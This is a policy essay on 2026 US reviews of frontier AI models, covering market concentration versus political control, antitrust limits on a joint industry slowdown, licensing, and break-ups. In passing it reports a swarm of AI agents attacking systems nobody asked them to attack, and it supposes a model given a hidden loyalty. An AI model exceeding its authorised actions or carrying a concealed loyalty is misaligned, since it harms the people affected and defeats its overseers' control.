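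Longer or more frequent delays could matter more. In the free-entry example, each of four frontier developers earned $4.4 billion a year from its model and kept $400 million after paying for training. A 13-day delay like GPT-5.6's would cost such a developer about $157 million if it made no sales in the meantime. A 30-day delay would cost $362 million, nearly all of its annual profit.

A review can take longer than the delay it causes, because officials can test an early version while the developer finishes its work. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, which leaves developers less work to do during the review.

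Prices kept falling during the reviews. Terra, the middle version of GPT-5.6, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives Terra's price as $2.50 per million input tokens and that of Luna, the cheapest version, as $1. The restrictions covered these versions as well as the most powerful one, so most customers waited 13 days for the lower prices. A single launch isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI would have charged less without the review.

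The effect on smaller developers is harder to judge, because being left out of the framework could help or hurt them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes both possibilities. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles if its model didn't need a review. But customers might prefer closed models that the government appeared to have approved, much as websites dropped small suppliers under the EU's privacy law.

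Secrecy also harms small developers, which cannot tell investors whether their next model will face a review if they do not know what counts as state-of-the-art. Nolan reports that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. If the trusted partners include a start-up's competitors, those competitors can build products on a new model before the start-up has tried it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand among companies for a place on the list.

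These harms are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a smaller developer lost customers or funding because of them. Developers of open models had the clearest of the possible gains, because their exemption lets them release new models without a pause. The exemption also keeps some pressure on the prices of closed models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a "closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

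Chinese developers also benefit from that exemption. War on the Rocks argued that each unpredictable pause in American access could push customers towards cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good. If many customers switched, the worldwide market might become less concentrated while American developers lost sales. Two short interruptions are not enough to show whether customers would switch, especially since they expected the American models back within weeks.

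### Who decided on access

The reviews changed control over the models much more clearly than they changed the market.

| Case | Who decided | Published rule | Way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Commerce Department | Export-control law, with no detailed reasons in the letter to Anthropic | A written order existed to challenge; the two sides settled by negotiation |
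| Mythos 5 partners, from 26 June | Government officials, together with Anthropic | None for choosing the partners | No public procedure |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June–9 July | White House offices made the request; the government approved the first customers | None | OpenAI could refuse, at its own risk |
| Models under the August framework | The NSA's director designates them; various officials review them | Classified test and unpublished framework | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |

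Before the summer, private companies made the same kinds of decisions with little more accountability. Anthropic chose its first Mythos users itself, and organisations it left out had no right of appeal. The reviews moved part of that decision from unelected company leaders to officials working for an elected president. Voters can eventually remove a president, but the selection process is secret, so they can hardly judge it.

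When one office decides who may use several developers' models, applicants also lose alternatives. A hospital that Anthropic turned away could once have asked OpenAI for early access to its cybersecurity model. If the same officials choose for both companies, one refusal can shut the hospital out of both models.

The Commerce Department issued the export order, two White House offices approached OpenAI, and the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. All of them answer to the president, so they cannot check him as a court or a legislature could. Dividing the work among them also makes it harder for a developer to know whose agreement it needs.

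The framework may restrain company leaders in one useful way. During a government review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit employees' access and record who uses it, according to Axios. But a developer asked to submit a nearly finished model can use earlier versions freely, and one that wants to keep its best model secret can decline to take part.

During those 30 days, officials might have better access to the model than most of the developer's staff. The public would depend on the officials' restraint instead of the company's. The NSA has legitimate reasons to test a hacking model before criminals can use one, but the model could also help the agency break into computers. Outsiders couldn't distinguish testing from hacking without knowing how the agency had used the model.

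No public evidence shows that officials used the reviews for a political purpose. Conner imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other's, or one that secretly demands changes to a model's political content. Secrecy is still a problem in the actual reviews. OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the government, and although all of them may have improved security, outsiders have no published standard to check them against.

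OpenAI's case is also limited as evidence because the company accepted the request, so nobody knows what officials would have done if it had refused. The absence of punishment doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed willingly or under threat, since there was no refusal to punish in either case.

### The Pentagon dispute as a comparison

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense shows how much pressure the government could put on a developer without controlling a model's release. The company's contract prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk". The Brennan Center reported in June that a federal judge had found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The administration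 continued to defend it in court.

This is strong evidence that abolishing licensing would not protect developers from political pressure. A government that buys large amounts of AI can punish a supplier through its purchasing decisions. Competition may make this easier. According to Conner, OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The department might have hesitated longer if it had had only one possible supplier.

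The dispute also shows why control over release puts more pressure on a company than the designation did. The designation threatened Anthropic's government business, and the company fought it in court without accepting the department's terms. The export order stopped hundreds of millions of people from using a product within hours. Anthropic complied immediately and ended the standoff by adding safeguards and promising closer cooperation.

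The two cases are hard to compare because the demands were so different. Anthropic objected in principle to the military uses the department wanted, but it already supported safety testing and thought the government should be able to block dangerous models. It was also preparing to go public, which Bove considers a reason to avoid open conflict. The company might have made the same promises if asked politely.

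OpenAI's experience fits the argument about informal pressure better. The designation and the export order were official acts that a judge could examine. The White House's request to OpenAI left much less to challenge, because OpenAI had formally agreed to it.

### The three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a public one. By December 2026 its members had proposed the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, but none is law. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI oversight should be in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

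All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. The department is a civilian agency, but it issued the order against Anthropic, and its head answers to the president. The bills would therefore change the rules officials must follow more than whom those officials answer to.

| Proposal | What happens before release | Likely effect on the market | How officials could stop a model |
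|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in mid-2026 | No legal approval, but officials may expect an agreement | Short delays for the leaders, uncertainty for companies outside the talks | An informal request or an export order |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model | Possible delay for every covered model | Refusing, or not answering unless the law sets a binding deadline |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The developer may proceed unless the government blocks the model | Little delay for models that nobody objects to | Deciding to block it |
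| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators test the model, including before internal use | Possible delay to research as well as sales | Deciding to block it, possibly before staff use it |

Under the MONITOR Act, OpenAI would have needed approval before launching GPT-5.6 in June, and a slow reply would have kept the model from the public, just as the White House's request did. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to block the model openly or let OpenAI release it, so a reporter or a judge would have had a decision to examine.

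The SAFE AI draft would have involved the government earlier, before OpenAI's own staff used the model. This would do the most to reveal a model that a company's leaders wanted to keep for themselves. It could also slow research at the leading developers, and smaller developers might catch up a little if they were exempt.

For smaller developers, the choice among the bills probably matters less than the threshold and the cost of testing. An approval rule that applied to only four companies could hinder market entry less than a lighter rule that applied to 40. Publishing the rule would help in either case, because a company just below the threshold could plan for it instead of trying to find out what officials had told its larger competitors at the White House.

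A new law might also create a fair process for blocking models but let officials keep using export controls outside it, so a president could ignore the new safeguards whenever they were inconvenient. Conner wants disclosure and access to the courts to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal power the government uses. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had a right to the government's reasons on 12 June.

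## Why arguments about one worry are applied to the other

The 28 organisations that asked President Trump to publish his framework for reviewing AI models kept their economic argument separate from their political one. Many other people who argue about frontier AI start with a claim about prices and end with one about control, or the reverse, without stating the premise that links the two. A dispute in autumn 2026 over whether developers could agree to slow down shows how this happens.

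### How the two worries get mixed up

Arguments about one worry are applied to the other partly because both worries are described in the same words. "Concentration" can mean that a few companies make most of the sales, or that a few people decide things for everyone. "Power" can mean the ability to raise prices or the ability to coerce. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, moves between these meanings within a few lines, complaining first that AI lacks a truly competitive market and then that people need the permission of a few individuals to work at the frontier.

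One of Konwinski's examples involves both meanings. Anthropic had a policy that could silently make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models, and it reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. The policy could have hampered rivals, which is a market harm. It also let Anthropic decide in secret what researchers could do with its model, which would be troubling even if no rival lost a sale. Konwinski objects mainly to the secret decision, because Anthropic assumed it had the right to decide.

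His remedy is a research commons that would use public and philanthropic money to give independent scientists frontier-scale computing power. He admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest developers. The leaders of those developers would therefore still have the strongest models, but outsiders would understand the models better and could more easily spot abuse.

Both worries also start from the fact that there are few frontier developers. An economist may read this as a warning about prices, and a political scientist as a warning about coups. Neither can easily see the facts that would settle whether they are right, such as what an answer costs to produce or which models a developer keeps for its own staff. The number of companies is easy to find, so people use it as evidence for both harms.

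The law encourages the same mistake. A customer who overpaid because of a cartel can sue under antitrust law for three times the loss. Campaign finance and lobbying rules cover some kinds of corporate influence, but no US statute lets a citizen sue a company because its leaders have too much control over AI. Someone who fears that control therefore has a reason to describe it as a market harm. The chatbot subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 did roughly this. Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements governed its safety, but their legal claim was that they would get less for their subscriptions.

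The term "regulatory capture" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either harm. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* illustrates it with drug companies that design an approval process too expensive for makers of cheap generic drugs, so patients would pay more. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, uses the term for an undemocratic licensing board that decides who may build the most powerful technology on the planet. In that case, the people harmed are all those the board could shut out.

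The two kinds of capture can occur separately. A developer might persuade a licensor to overlook a secret model without hurting any competitor's sales. Or a licensor might keep newcomers out to please established companies, even while a legislature and the courts watched everything it did.

Finally, people with different motives often support the same policy. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. The Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and the bootleggers because they sold more when legal shops were closed. Politicians could use the Baptists' reasons to defend the laws in public.

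A researcher who fears a catastrophe and a company that wants fewer rivals could both ask for AI licensing. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting fewer rivals.

Opponents of licensing form similar coalitions. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, as saying that a "DMV for AI" (the DMV issues American driving licences) would create long queues for model approval. Sacks also accused Amodei of believing that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". A start-up founder might agree with Sacks because of the queues, and a civil libertarian because of the restricted access.

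Yandle's story explains who supports a law, but it can't show whether the law is good. A Sunday ban on alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers got rich from it. In AI, one person may also have both motives. Amodei could sincerely fear his company's technology and still profit if his rivals slowed down.

### The proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower AI progress and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that development could become too fast for people to control. The second was that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

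His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast their models improved. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The middle step caused the dispute, because under it competitors would agree on how quickly to improve their products. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals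 the same day. Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption.

The idea of an antitrust exemption predated the essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. In July, senior employees of several developers had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

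On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They objected to rivals agreeing that progress should be slower than it would be under competition, but not to a company choosing on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption.

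### What antitrust law makes of a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

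The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit, and is greatest if they sign a pact. If each developer decides alone to pause, even under public pressure, there is no agreement to condemn. Felstead considers a middle version easier to defend, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders a pause when a model fails a test. But the promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

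On this account, the subscribers may have the most trouble showing that there was an agreement. Three executives who publicly praise a fourth executive's essay have not obviously promised him anything. The companies could lose this defense if they then did what the essay proposes.

Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public.

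An invented example shows why that assumption might fail here. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and the table gives the first developer's profit.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows down | $5bn | $2bn |
| The developer races | $7bn | $4bn |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by racing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and earn $4 billion each, although each would earn $5 billion if both slowed down. A price-fixing cartel has the same structure, because each member would like the others to keep to the agreement while it cheats. A court therefore can't tell from the companies' incentives whether it is looking at a cartel or a safety agreement.

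An agreement between two developers to slow down can reduce the harm from accidents to other people, which a price-fixing cartel does not do. Suppose the agreement earns the developers $2 billion between them, costs customers $3 billion in delayed improvements, and reduces the expected damage from accidents from $10 billion to $4 billion. Potential accident victims gain $6 billion, so society is $5 billion better off. A court that ignored the accidents would see only that customers lost more than the developers gained.

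None of these numbers measures political power. The same slowdown could leave control of AI unchanged, or it could create a private committee of four chief executives who decide what everyone else may have.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the replies to Amodei concerned either the market or control, but several speakers mixed them.

| Speaker | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The subscribers | A joint slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable | Prices and output |
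| Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer | Private agreements between powerful companies must not govern AI safety | Control |
| Senator Josh Hawley | An exemption would let the companies collude and stifle competition | Prices and output, though he also called them the most powerful companies in history |
| The Trump administration | The request for an exemption is "moat-digging" | Prices and output |
| President Trump | Strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it | Output |
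| Karpf | Amodei should not be the one who sets the pace | Control |
| Hanley and Rao | The request for an exemption is a ruse | The companies' motives |

A moat, in investors' slang, is whatever protects a business from its competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. The accusation of moat-digging fits better the wider the exemption is. Companies that only compare safety test results don't keep anyone out of the market. A joint limit on progress could protect the leaders' position, but it might also let a competitor outside the agreement catch up.

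FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted AI companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a company that believed AI was dangerous might want a law and permission to cooperate until Congress passed one.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse but offered a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrived in Washington. Their charge is more plausible if the companies can already do what they say they need the exemption for. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate implies. Felstead's analysis suggests that the law no longer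 permits such work once the companies promise one another to slow down.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects answers from antitrust experts of varied political views. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. A company could, for example, describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One contributor said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition.

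Another contributor opposed any weighing of safety against competition, because it is beyond the agencies' "remit and expertise" and would invite them to consider other social goals. Shapiro's warning about political power in merger cases is similar. This is a sensible limit on antitrust agencies, but it means that their approval or disapproval of a slowdown doesn't show who should control it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) criticises Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them severely, but evaluators whom a company invites in are not backed by such penalties.

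Karpf's objection would remain even if a slowdown cost customers nothing. It would also remain if courts banned joint slowdowns, because each chief executive would then set the pace alone.

The White House's response left that problem largely unsolved. On 29 September it hosted the leading technology companies and announced an accord with them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration had opposed an exemption on competition grounds, yet it left the companies' leaders in charge of safety at their own companies. The accord did recommend steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

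In that second essay, published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Felstead had already called a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. But a law would move decisions about pace from company leaders to officials, so it would raise all the questions about who controls the licensor.

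### Howard's argument against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made one of the earliest full arguments that licensing protects incumbents and therefore concentrates political power. He wrote it in July 2023, two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

Howard reasons that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's own staff still have the full model, which they can adapt freely and use to build the next one, so they pull further ahead of everyone else. A licence makes it harder for newcomers to catch up, and the few insiders could become "more powerful than any state".

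In the essay, Howard also makes the ordinary market argument that centralisation reduces competition and so leads to higher prices and less innovation. This adds little to his political conclusion, which would follow from the insiders' exclusive access even if they sold their chatbots at cost.

The argument that protecting incumbents concentrates political power depends on the premise that the companies a licence protects have AI that outsiders can't match, and that nobody can stop them from misusing it. This premise holds if AI is capable enough to coerce people, if the licence keeps strong open-weight models off the market, and if the licence regulates public releases but not what insiders do. Many licensing proposals meet the last condition.

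The premise fails if the licence requires outside inspection of internal models, because the protected companies then face a new check. It is also weaker while free models remain only months behind the best ones. The previous step may also fail, because a cheap licence need not reduce the number of frontier developers, as the free-entry example showed.

Howard also argues that licensing can't work, because people can steal models or train their own for around $100 million. He still fears concentration because only rich or unscrupulous groups, not the public, would get the full models. A dozen such groups would also be frightening, but that outcome differs from a few licensed companies dominating everyone.

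His essay names two possible holders of supreme power, the companies and the licensing board, which he calls "potentially the most powerful group in the world". They can't both be supreme. If the board can stop a company, it is a check on the company, and the danger is whoever controls the board. If it can't, the board hardly matters, and the danger is the companies. A licensing law needs different safeguards in each case.

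### Competition and break-ups as protection

The opposite inference is that, because prices are falling and the lead keeps changing hands, nobody could gain dangerous power. The subscribers' complaint includes a mild version of this argument, that a competitive market allows for responsibility as well as progress.

This argument depends on the premise that a company that can't overcharge its customers can't coerce anyone either. The premise is reasonable while developers sell models about as strong as the ones they keep, because the courts, the press and rival companies can then buy AI as good as any that someone might use against them. It fails when a developer holds back its best model, because you can't tell how strong that model is from the competition among models on sale.

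Competition between developers also doesn't restrain their government. It may even help the government find a willing supplier. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI agreed to provide the Pentagon with AI for classified work.

People who think the market is too concentrated sometimes hope that breaking up the largest developers would prevent a seizure of power. They assume that the danger comes from one company's size and that the companies created by the break-up would check each other. Suppose one developer has half of the computing power used for frontier training, and two others have a quarter each. Splitting the largest in two leaves four developers with a quarter each, and none can put more computing power into the next model than the others.

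The current model is harder to divide. Unlike a factory, which can go to only one of two successor companies, the model can be copied to both, and both would need it to stay in business. The break-up would leave two groups with the strongest AI instead of one. If somebody had given the model a hidden loyalty, both copies would have it.

Break-ups are also slow. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. A capability lead might matter for only a few months, so a court would have to order the break-up long before anyone knew the lead was dangerous.

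A break-up would do more good if it separated things that a plotter needs together. If one company designed AI, ran most of the country's data centres and built military robots, its leaders might need nobody else. If three companies did these things separately, the leaders of one would have to persuade the other two, either of which could refuse or call the police. Splitting a company that only trains models would achieve much less. No break-up would stop a head of government who could give orders to all the resulting companies.

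### Cartels and power grabs

In the slowdown dispute, the charge of forming a cartel often came with a political accusation. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, featured the charge that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Two days earlier, the left-leaning New Republic had published Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) under the label "Regulatory capture". Noah wanted regulation but didn't want it left to Anthropic and OpenAI. The two critics could both oppose a private agreement, but for different reasons.

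A cartel is a power grab only if the agreement that limits output also lets its members coerce people or escape control. Cartel agreements don't usually do this. Companies that fix the price of cement overcharge their customers, but they can't put anyone in prison, and a court can fine them.

An AI agreement could meet the condition in a few ways. The members might decide which outsiders may train strong models and ask chip suppliers to cut off the others. They might choose the evaluators and keep the reports secret. Or they might limit only what they sell. The last would be the most dangerous, because each company could keep improving its internal models while the public waited for weaker ones, and the gap between insiders and everyone else would grow.

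An agreement that slowed training itself would have the opposite effect. Company leaders would get stronger AI later, and courts and legislatures would have more time to prepare. Amodei's proposal is mostly of this kind, since he wants to limit how fast capabilities advance, and his evaluators would look at training as well as finished models. Subscribers might lose just as much under either agreement, so no one could tell from that harm which one the companies had made.

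The embedded evaluators matter more for political power than the speed limit does, because a company that isn't well inspected could announce a slowdown and secretly race ahead. Good inspection would make it hard for even a fast developer to hide a model. Antitrust law does not prohibit outside inspectors as such, and Lawfare suggested in March that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Developers could accept much of the protection against secret models without agreeing on how fast to go.

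### The case for treating them as one problem

Antimonopoly scholars, who follow the tradition of Louis Brandeis, would reject much of this analysis because they regard economic and political power as one problem. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman examine concentration at each layer of the AI industry, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. Their remedies come largely from the law of railways, telephone networks and other utilities. For example, a cloud company might have to serve all AI developers on equal terms, or might be barred from making models. They also favour public options, such as computing power provided by the government.

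On this view, separating the two worries favours incumbents. If an antitrust agency looks only at prices, and no other agency is responsible for examining private political power, a critic who worries about control has nowhere to complain. Asking for proof that the two worries are linked makes matters worse, because the proof may arrive only after a company has become too powerful to restrain.

The point about institutions is right. There is a legal gap, and it is one reason people bring political complaints to antitrust courts. An agency that declines to consider control should not give the impression that somebody else is considering it.

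The point about proof is partly right, because a government can act on a premise that is probably false if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose that blocking a merger costs customers $2 billion, and that the merger has a 1% chance of leading to political harm as bad as losing $500 billion. The expected political harm is $5 billion, so blocking the merger is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $500 million and the merger should go ahead. Writing out the premise shows which probability the government has to estimate, and doesn't commit it to waiting for certainty.

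Incumbents can also benefit when people treat the two worries as one. A developer accused of having too much control can point to falling prices and five competitors. That answer is convincing only to someone who treats competition and accountability as the same thing. A critic who distinguishes them can accept that prices are falling and still ask who has seen the developer's internal models.

The unified view is most persuasive about rules that help with both problems. For example, a rule requiring a cloud company to serve every developer on equal terms would bar it from denying computing power to its competitors and from cutting off a newspaper's AI supplier to please a politician. Customers who could challenge a refusal in court would get better prices and have more freedom.

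The Brandeisian argument is less convincing about government. Brandeis's followers worry mainly about private companies, and several of their remedies give officials a larger role. A public AI service that an independent board ran for everyone on equal terms could lower prices and reduce people's dependence on a few companies. If the service's director instead answered only to the president, customers might get the same low prices, but the president would have a supply of frontier AI that no company could withhold.
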